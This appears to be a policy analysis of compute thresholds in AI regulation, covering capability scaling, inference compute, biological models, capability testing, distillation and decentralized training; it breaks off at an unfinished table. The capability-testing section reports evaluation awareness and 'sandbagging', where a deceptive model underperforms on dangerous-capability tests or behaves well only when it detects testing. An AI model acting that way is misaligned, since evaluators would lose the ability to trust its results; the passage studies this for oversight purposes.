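Across larger collections of models, more compute still goes with more capability. In Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP goes with a score about 12 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain is about 17 points, with much more scatter. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 did better than older ones trained with the same compute. Nobody had estimated the compute of many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, so the analysis leaves out many of the models that a law based on compute is meant to catch.

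The relationship between training compute and test scores seems to be weaker among large models than among small ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, adjusting for when a model came out and who made it. Among the major developers' models, the coefficient on the logarithm of compute was 1.10 for those below the median compute and 0.47 for those above it, so the same proportional increase in compute went with less than half as much improvement in the upper group. The standard errors, 0.24 and 0.12, make the exact ratio uncertain, and part of the difference may arise because the test leaves little room for improvement once a model answers most questions correctly. But legal thresholds apply to the upper group, so the average across all models probably overstates how well those thresholds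 work.

Any single test has these blind spots. To avoid them, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, using the results of models that took several tests to estimate how difficult each test is. Epoch AI describes general capability as strongly correlated with both training compute and release date. These two are hard to separate because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the index, addresses this by comparing models of different sizes within one family, where the data and algorithms stay the same. Only three families had enough data for the main analysis, with around five models in each. An alternative analysis uses every model with a compute estimate, which gives a larger sample but mixes the effect of compute with that of better methods.

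The index also shows that something other than pre-training became important around April 2024. Its best score rose about 90 per cent faster after that month than before, which Epoch AI notes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The training compute of the best models grew unusually slowly in the same period, so a regulator who watched only that measure would have thought progress was slowing down.

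### Predicting which abilities will appear

Even if training compute correlated closely with average scores, it would not predict when a model becomes able to do a particular dangerous thing. Hooker argues that scaling laws have only been shown to predict pre-training loss. Specific abilities improve much less regularly with compute. Code generation has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while some other abilities have appeared suddenly. Each data point in a scaling study is an entire model, so researchers often have fewer than 100. Hooker adds that neither the White House nor the EU justified the compute threshold it chose.

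Heim and Koessler point out that some of the sudden jumps come from the way researchers score models. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the share of tasks it solves rises from 11 to 60 per cent. This might not reassure a regulator, since a cyberattack also tends to succeed only if every step works.

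The two sides agree that nobody can predict what a model larger than any before it will do, but they draw different conclusions. Hooker concludes that governments have no scientific basis for drawing a line at any particular amount of compute. Heim and Koessler think somebody should look at such a model carefully. Both seem right, since the uncertainty is a good reason to test the largest models and to distrust the exact number. Hooker's objection is much more damaging to a training cap than to a threshold that triggers testing, because a cap would forbid a model based on an uncertain prediction, with no test afterwards to correct a mistake.

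Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index that combines compute with tests relevant to the risks they care about. This would give new government institutes a steady supply of models to practise on. However, the rule would flag the same share of models however many were dangerous. It would catch the top tenth even if every model were harmless, and would miss most of the dangerous ones if they made up a third of the total. The index would also depend on test results that arrive only after training.

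### Capability from inference compute

A developer or a user can make a finished model more capable by using more compute on each problem. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose it finds a flaw in some software in 5 per cent of its attempts, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. After 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 per cent.

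The extra computation is large compared with an ordinary answer but tiny compared with training. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 10^14 FLOP, while 100 attempts of 50,000 tokens each take a total of about 10^18, ten thousand times as much. The European threshold is ten million times higher than that total. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing inference, no existing compute threshold imposes a duty that depends on inference.

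Toby Ord, a philosopher, warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that extra inference could make a model below a threshold as powerful as the models above it. The main obstacle at the time was that many methods stopped helping after a while. In the example above, 100 attempts are no better than one if the model has no chance of success, and they are hard to use if no program can recognise a success. But Ord includes a chart from ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI reasoning, in which performance kept improving as compute increased 10,000-fold.

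Legislators could try to count inference compute as well, but the total is hard to define. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) gives some reasons. Several organisations may run the same AI agent without knowing about each other. One agent may store partial results that another uses later. If an agent keeps learning while it works, it is unclear where inference ends and training begins. The benefit of extra computation also varies with the task and the model, so no single number would correspond to a level of ability. The paper instead proposes regulating agents by how independently they operate, which has more to do with what people let a model do than with how it was built.

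Ord suggests a different fix that still counts training compute. A law could cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also any model above a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, whose post-training lets it benefit from a lot of inference. The lower threshold would bring in DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was pre-trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its pre-training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold but well above Ord's lower one. But at Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs only about $700,000 in chip rental. Many small developers can afford that, and nearly everyone now wants to train reasoning models, so the rule would give up much of the relief for small firms that makes compute thresholds attractive.

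### Narrow biological models

The problem is worse for specialised models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as protein or DNA sequences. Heim and Koessler explain that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the training compute that general-purpose models do. A model that could help someone design a dangerous virus might therefore fall far below the order's general threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

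The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, covered a different set of developers. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that much compute costs about $70,000, and 100 H100 chips could supply it in a month, which university laboratories can manage. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, exceeded the threshold sixfold and that many others came within a factor of ten of it, but that none of them seemed to present a noticeably different risk from earlier models.

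The wording also left a gap, because the lower threshold applied only to models trained mostly on biological sequences. Hooker names two models, Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b, that can work with biological sequences but would probably not have counted as biological.

Heim and Koessler themselves doubt that compute works as a filter for specialised models. Data quality matters much more for single-purpose tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, than for general models, and researchers have not established good scaling laws for these tools. A threshold might make more sense for language models trained on biological sequences, but the evidence for that is also limited. General measures of capability are no better at identifying specialised models. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model can score low on Epoch's capability index while being very capable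 in its own field.

That order is no longer in force, and the European and Californian thresholds apply only to general-purpose models. A narrow biological model can now fall outside both, however much compute was used to train it. The first condition therefore fails for this kind of danger. Lowering the thresholds would not help much, because thresholds low enough to cover the dangerous tools would also cover many ordinary biology tools.

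### Testing what a model can do

The direct way to identify models that can break into computers is to measure how well they do it. Governor Newsom wanted something similar when he asked for rules based on actual risks, and the federal government has since tried it. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which contains no compute threshold. The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

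The steps that follow are voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the two sides may choose those partners together. The order rules out using this section to create any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on 3 August that the framework had met its deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. The advantage of secrecy is that developers cannot train a model to do well or badly on questions they have never seen, but it also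 prevents outsiders from judging whether the test is any good.

The order could catch a small model with exceptional hacking skills, which a compute threshold would miss, but only if the developer volunteers the model. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

A compulsory version would fix the first of these problems but leave others. Heim and Koessler stress that it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the answer a lot, so a model may fail a test only because the testers worded it badly. Thorough tests take a lot of expert work. They also come late, since a developer can run them only during or after training, and outsiders need far more access to check a test result than to check a compute figure. Transformer adds that without some cheaper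 filter, the government would have to demand these tests for every new model. That would ruin many start-ups and mean thousands of tests on models that obviously pose no such danger.

Capability tests have a further problem that measuring compute does not. A test is informative only if the model behaves as it would elsewhere, and some models can tell that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during its evaluations that somebody seemed to be testing it. Heim and Koessler call the resulting danger "sandbagging": a company might make its model underperform on a dangerous-capability test, or a deceptive model might underperform on its own.

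How much this matters depends on what the test measures. If testers want to know whether a model behaves well when it detects no monitoring, a model that recognises the test can spoil the result by behaving well. Hiding an ability is harder, because the model has to fail deliberately and consistently. Heim and Koessler recommend that testers fine-tune the model and use other enhancements to bring out its full abilities, which should expose some deliberate failures, though nobody can be sure that it exposes all of them. A model cannot change the number of operations used to train it. This is a good reason to keep counting compute even where better tests exist, because a very large model that does surprisingly badly on a test should be examined further.

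### Regulating companies instead of models

In 2025, the compute-threshold critic Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed instead to regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful models. The law would identify these companies by something like their spending on AI research and development. It would apply to a company's conduct as a whole, so regulators would not have to decide which individual models are dangerous.

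Applying the rules to companies rather than individual models avoids several of the problems above. A company above the threshold would have the same duties whether its model used a lot of compute or a little compute and a lot of post-training. The rules could cover models used only inside the company, the amount of inference the company lets its agents use, and its computer security, since a single large training run is a poor guide to any of these.

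How well a company-size threshold works depends on how the law measures size. A revenue threshold like California's $500 million is easy to check from a company's accounts, but it misses a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and has nothing to sell yet. A threshold based on AI research spending catches that start-up, but somebody has to define what counts as AI research, and companies would have a reason to classify spending as something else or split it among subsidiaries. Both thresholds miss a small firm that cheaply distils a strong model or adds a dangerous ability to somebody else's open-weight model.

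The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 also attaches commitments to companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that six companies voluntarily agreed to monitor their models during training and after release, and to have an internal team and outside auditors check the controls. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of December 2026. The accord covers much of what a compute threshold misses. But it applies only to companies that chose to sign it, and a company-based law would need some compulsory cutoff to cover the others.

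### What each trigger would catch, miss and cost

| Trigger | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Large general-purpose models, before training starts | Narrow biological tools, and smaller models that owe their abilities to post-training or inference | Cheap to measure, with some needless testing of harmless models |
| Lower threshold for reasoning models | Models like DeepSeek-R1 | Narrow tools, and very small models | Duties for many small developers |
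| Lower threshold for biological models | Large models trained mainly on biological sequences | Models with mixed training data, and tools that depend more on good data than on compute | Duties for university laboratories |
| Capability test | Dangerous models of any size, in the fields tested | Abilities that nobody tests for or that a model conceals | Expert work on every model, with no answer before training |
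| Company revenue | All the models of established companies, including internal ones | Rich companies with few sales, and small developers | Cheap to check |
| Company spending on AI research | All the models of well-funded developers | Small developers who build on others' work | Disputes over what counts as research |
| Number of users | Widely used models | Models in internal use, and new models before they become popular | Cheap to count, but only after release |

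How a law combines these triggers matters as much as which ones it uses. California's heavier duties apply only above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a developer below either one avoids them. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on grounds that include its capabilities, the quality of its training data and its number of users. Transformer notes that some versions of California's Senate Bill 1047 would also have covered models with similar capabilities to those above the threshold, and calls the clause "a bit of a fudge".

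This is an imperfect solution, because the clause only helps once somebody notices the smaller model. Still, combining triggers is the best available answer to Hooker's objection. The compute threshold gives early warning about the largest models, and the power to designate others covers at least some of the models that the threshold misses. On present evidence, a threshold of 10^25 with such a power meets the first condition reasonably well for general-purpose models. A threshold of 10^26 alone would probably have missed many of the best models of 2024 and 2025, and neither threshold does much about narrow biological tools.

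## How soon can smaller developers match a large model with less compute?

According to published estimates, developers will be able to match one of today's largest models with a hundredth of its training compute in one to four years. They can do so sooner by training on a stronger model's answers or by downloading a strong model. This makes it hard for a training limit to keep any particular ability out of reach for long. But the improvements that help small developers also help large ones, who usually reach a new ability first, so a limit may still give governments some warning.

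### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Most measurements of it also include improvements in training data, so Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Suppose the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor of g every year. A developer with R times less compute than the first one to reach it then has to wait

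t = ln R / ln g

years to catch up. If the capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, a developer with 10^24 FLOP has a hundred times less. The wait is 4.2 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, 2.6 years if it falls sixfold, and 1.1 years if it falls sixtyfold. Researchers have published all three rates.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, uses the same range. Barnett argues that as the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, a government has to keep lowering its threshold to cover that capability, and the necessary hardware eventually becomes too small to monitor. He thinks regulation based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. An H100, a data-centre chip, would now need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.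 Cutting that to one year would take 8.2 years at the threefold rate, 5.0 at the sixfold rate and 2.2 at the sixtyfold rate, if progress continued for that long.

### Why the estimates differ

The lowest of the three rates comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and looks only at pre-training. The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses newer models and the combined test scores behind Epoch AI's index. It assumes that a model's capability is

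capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The comparison within model families gives k, and each new model's score and compute then reveal its b. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and k was 0.168 on average, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The weak point in this estimate is k. Meta's Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of about 4, and its Llama 3.1 family about 20. Across the three families used, the plausible range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year.

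The highest rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on a widely used index. Within each group, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for the least training compute. A weighted average of the lines gives almost sixtyfold a year, while the median line gives sixteenfold.

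The median is more credible because a few odd models distort the average. At one capability level, the trend line implies a 30,000-fold improvement each year. It starts with Grok 3, an xAI model that used an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute, according to outside estimates. Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. His overall estimate is a twentyfold improvement each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200.

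Scher also checked the trend against two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests. That is close to what the sixtyfold rate predicts. However, the newer model writes out much longer reasoning and so uses more compute to run, which means some of the apparent saving in training compute is a shift to inference compute.

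The studies also measure different things. Ho and colleagues wanted to know how much improved methods raise the capability of the best models, so in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* they tried to exclude distilled models, which owe part of their ability to another model's training. Scher wanted to know how fast other developers catch up, and included distilled models because those developers can use whatever models already exist.

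The relevant measure for a training limit is the speed of catching up, so the old threefold figure is probably too low. Scher's figures are probably somewhat high. A critic commenting on his article pointed out that developers increasingly tune new models to do well on the tests and that some test questions leak into the training data, but agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. Epoch AI's guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. At tenfold a year, the hundredfold reduction takes two years.

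DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would match it with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. His critic disputed his method but made a similar prediction of 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The rate might also change if AI systems take over more of the work of AI research. Tadepalli (2026) modelled this scenario in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In 49 per cent of his simulations, progress kept accelerating even when hardware and the number of human researchers were fixed. The speed of efficiency gains was the largest source of uncertainty, because estimates differ by a factor of ten. A threshold based on past rates could therefore become outdated much sooner than planned.

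### Gains that depend on scale

There is some evidence that small developers benefit less than these averages suggest. Ho and colleagues estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the source of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer, the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at small scale, while multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7.

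The benefit of the transformer grew with the size of the training run. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gains they can explain (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

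If that is right, part of the measured progress came from training larger models every year, which increased the benefit of the transformer, an idea from 2017. A developer trying to match a 2026 model with a hundredth of the compute already uses a transformer and can't gain from that switch again. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress at small scales has been far slower than people assumed and that progress has favoured developers with more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version of this idea, in which better methods stop helping unless training compute keeps growing.

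The experiments left out post-training and used at most about 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the European threshold, so the conclusion about large models depends on a very long extrapolation. Gains that appear only at large scale also cannot explain why small models overtake larger ones within a year or two in Scher's data. Epoch AI suspects that better data, including data generated by other models, explains much of this overtaking. If so, small developers catch up quickly partly because the large models already exist.

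### Learning from a stronger model

To distil a stronger model, a developer collects a large set of questions and saves the answers that model (the "teacher") gives, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. The developer filters out answers that are wrong or badly written, then trains a smaller model (the "student") to predict the rest token by token, as it would with human-written text. This saves compute because the student learns from worked solutions instead of having to find them by trial and error.

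The savings can be large. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute spent on the teacher, as estimates of a student's training compute usually do.

Fine-tuning an open-weight model saves even more compute, because someone else has already done the pre-training. The developer downloads the parameters and needs only a few thousand to a few hundred thousand examples of the desired behaviour. These can come from people, a program that checks answers, or a stronger model, in which case the fine-tuning is also distillation.

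The Chinese company DeepSeek has documented all of these steps. Its technical report on V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024, estimates that renting the chips for the final training run would cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model made from V3 mainly by reinforcement learning. It then used R1 to produce about 800,000 worked examples and fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on them.

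One of those students, with 32 billion parameters, solved about 73 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size using only reinforcement learning, with no examples from R1, and it solved 47 per cent. For a small model, learning from a stronger model's examples worked much better than learning by trial and error.

### The distillation allegations of 2026

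American companies say some Chinese competitors have trained models on the outputs of American ones without permission. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also said that Chinese developers had at first mostly collected the American models' written reasoning, but had since moved on to combining artificial data, large-scale filtering and training on preferences.

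Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of the same practice, and at the end of the month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). China has publicly rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The same article cites a *South China Morning Post* report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data, so American developers may be copying Chinese models too.

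These accusations don't show how much of the Chinese models' capability comes from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure this across the Chinese industry. The number of exchanges with Claude doesn't show how much a model learned from the answers. The accusers also have an interest in the matter, since they sell competing products. Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026) reports that Anthropic cites the episode in support of restrictions on chip exports, arguing that distillation at this scale itself requires advanced chips.

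Even if the accusations are entirely true, the distillation would add very little to the compute counted toward a threshold. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, training a model of V3's size on all of them would take about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train V3. The EU's count also excludes the teacher model's compute.

The companies can make distillation harder by closing accounts and hiding their models' reasoning. But Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have also bought records of other people's conversations, and a company cannot prevent such purchases by policing its own accounts.

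Distillation can't begin until someone has trained the teacher model. Epoch AI points out that distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but does not by itself make a higher level possible. Student models can follow closely behind the best models, but a rule that delayed the best models would also delay the students that learn from them.

### How far behind open-weight models are

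The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones shows the combined effect of these forces. In October 2025, Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to estimate that the gap averaged about three months. That estimate is a year old, and it probably understates the largest developers' lead because it counts from a model's release, which may come after months of internal use.

Rankings are a rougher measure. Liu reported in February 2026 that models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot were among the top 15 on the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis. A lower place need not mean a long delay. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the ten best models of late 2025 within 0.2 points of one another on a scale where the best score rose by 0.55 points a year, a gap of four or five months between first place and tenth.

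All these measures average over many subjects. A model tuned for popular tests may look closer to the best closed models than it is, and a model that is three months behind them on average may be level with them, or a year behind, at breaking into computers. Results on hacking tasks, which the UK's AI Security Institute uses in its evaluations, are more informative for assessing a limit meant to prevent cyberattacks, but they don't measure what a model can do in biology.

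### What different developers can afford

"Small developers" could mean almost anyone outside a handful of companies, so the table below converts four illustrative budgets into compute at Heim and Koessler's prices. The last three columns show how long each developer would have to wait before it could train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

| Developer | Budget for chips | Training compute | Wait at 3× a year | Wait at 6× a year | Wait at 60× a year |
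|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $7,000 | 10^22 FLOP | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 2.2 years |
| Criminal group | $700,000 | 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| Start-up | $7 million | 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| Well-funded laboratory | $70 million | 10^26 FLOP | None | None | None |

Cheaper chips would shorten these waits somewhat. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a study which found that the computation AI chips deliver per dollar doubles about every two years. That would cut the hobbyist's wait at the sixfold rate from 5.1 years to 4.3. But the budgets leave out staff, data and experiments, and a criminal group would probably find skilled engineers harder to get than chips.

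Such a group would more likely download a model. Barnett estimates that the parameters of the top open-weight models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a small cluster. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold a one-terabyte model. Heim and Koessler's prices work out at roughly $1 an hour for each chip, so a hobbyist could rent 16 for about $400 a day and run such a model this week, instead of waiting years to train one.

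Developers also lose most of their control over a model once people can download it. Closed models often sit behind a separate program that blocks dangerous requests. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, points out that such protections don't work for open-weight models, because users can train them away. If nobody intervenes, he expects open models on consumer hardware to pose the risks that today's most advanced models do. A training limit can't affect models already published, and it can affect the next one only if the government learns what that model can do before its developer releases the parameters.

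### Whether thresholds speed up their own decline

In 2024, Dean Ball complained in Hyperdimensional that thresholds reward developers for using less compute. His complaint applies most to start-ups, universities and Chinese companies, because they have the least compute. His main example was Cohere's open model, which outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly an eighteenth of the parameters. He also described how Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had merged existing open models into a better one without training one from scratch.

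Ball thinks a threshold that rises with the largest models would do little for safety, because small developers soon catch up. But a fixed threshold would eventually cover much of the industry.

The general trend Ball describes is real, though his example, like Hooker's, counts parameters instead of FLOP. But thresholds probably contribute very little to the trend. A developer that spends $70 million on chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP saves $35 million by halving the compute, and avoiding some reports to a state office is a minor benefit by comparison. The threshold matters mainly to a developer whose planned run is just above it and who might trim the run to stay below.

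Ball's argument was about thresholds, but it is stronger against training caps, which would change the incentive much more. If nobody could legally use more than a fixed amount of compute, better methods would be the main way left to build a better model, and the most talented researchers would work on them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a long-term constraint on compute might lead to algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, which academic laboratories already try to develop.

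### The warning that large developers provide

Pilz, Heim and Brown accept that abilities spread, but explain why regulating the largest developers can still be useful. They distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" is that the same performance takes less investment, so more people can reach it. Training a model to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The "performance effect" is that the same investment produces a better model, which also helps large developers.

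Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance, and nobody can reach that level yet. As methods improve, the developer with the most compute gets there first. A medium-sized company follows later, and eventually an individual can do it too. By then the largest developer has moved on and may have discovered something else. A government that watches only the largest developers therefore learns about each new danger before it spreads, and can use the interval to prepare. For example, software companies could fix the flaws that a new model finds before weaker models can find them.

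The largest developers have also extended their lead by spending more every year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If this continued, the largest runs would be about 60 times bigger than now by the time a developer with 10^24 FLOP caught up with today's models at the sixfold rate.

Pilz and colleagues name several exceptions to their argument. If performance has a natural ceiling, the leaders stop pulling ahead and the others catch up. Some biological models are dangerous even when small, so a university laboratory might be the first to build a dangerous one. Large developers can also publish their parameters or have them stolen, which gives everyone the ability at once.

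A lead also helps only where defence is possible. A better protein model than a terrorist's does not guarantee a cure for whatever the terrorist designs. For such cases, Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of the dangerous ability itself.

How much warning a government gets depends on the fastest route by which others can get the ability. Judging by the table, a start-up that trains its own model with a tenth of the compute would take between seven months and two years. With distillation, it may take a few months. If the first developer publishes the parameters, there is no warning unless the law requires tests before release. Only the first of these estimates follows from the rate of algorithmic progress, so a government could not work out how long it has from that rate alone, even if it knew the rate exactly.

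A government that wants early warning of new abilities can raise its threshold as the largest models grow, because new abilities usually appear in those models, and only a few companies have to comply. If the government instead wants to keep an existing ability out of the wrong hands, it has to lower the threshold every year. At the sixfold rate, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 10^24 in less than three years, and would then apply to anyone who could spend $700,000 on chips. It would still not cover people who downloaded a model instead of training one.

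## Can a large model be trained without a large data centre?

Large models can be trained without a large data centre, but so far only at a scale well below the legal thresholds. Since 2024, several groups have trained language models on computers in different cities and on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. The largest run described below took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold and a two-hundredth of the Californian one. If much larger runs became practical this way, regulators could no longer count on finding them by looking for large data centres, and developers could more easily get the same result outside a limit's reach.

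### Why ordinary training needs fast links

One chip would take far too long to train a large model, so developers split the work among thousands. In the simplest method, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and reads a different part of each batch of text. From that part, the group computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter. Before the next batch, the groups average their gradients and make the same adjustment to every copy, which keeps the copies identical.

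The gradient contains one number for each parameter, and the chips exchange it at every step. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips update one another several times a second. Data centres have special networks for this. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and separate servers exchange tens. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, which is more than a thousand times slower than the link between servers.

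Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections in the ordinary way, with the machines exchanging updates after every step. The model has 671 billion parameters, and its training took about 235,000 steps. At 32 bits per number, each exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

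Ordinary training also requires the chips to work in step, so one broken chip can stop the whole run. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its 405-billion-parameter Llama model, about one every three hours. Meta owned the chips and could replace them, but a network of volunteers has to cope with computers that disconnect permanently without warning.

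### Training separately and averaging the changes

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method that needs far fewer exchanges, called DiLoCo (for "distributed low-communication"). As Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe it, each round has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
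3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved and sends that change.
4. The system averages the changes and uses the average to update the shared copy.
5. Every site restarts from the updated copy.

If θ is the shared copy, θ_i is the copy at site i after H steps, and there are k sites, the average change is

Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θ_i).

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of all the copies. Douillard and colleagues got better results by adding momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so that the shared copy keeps moving in directions common to several rounds.

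In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight sites trained a model of 150 million parameters and shared their updates once every 500 steps, 500 times less often than in ordinary training. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and compute. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. Running eight times as many steps in sequence reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. Perplexity was only 2.9 per cent higher when the sites shared updates every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50.

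The largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Later work also found that training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI reports that using eight sites instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. A simple extrapolation suggests that a run with 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as an ordinary run to produce an equally good model.

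### The bandwidth for a 72-billion-parameter model

Developers can reduce the traffic further by compressing what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes and rounded each to one of four values. The site stored what it had left out and added it to the next round's changes, so that small but persistent changes eventually got through. Lidin and colleagues say this cut the traffic more than 146-fold.

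Both methods are necessary because of the time it takes to send the changes. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. At 100 megabits (0.0125 gigabytes) per second, sending that much data takes 11,520 seconds, or 3.2 hours. Compression by a factor of 146 leaves about 1 gigabyte, which takes about 80 seconds to send. The table assumes that 30 steps take 20 minutes, as they did in the Covenant run, and counts only the time to send one set of changes.

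| Method | Sent each time | Time to send | Computing between exchanges | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
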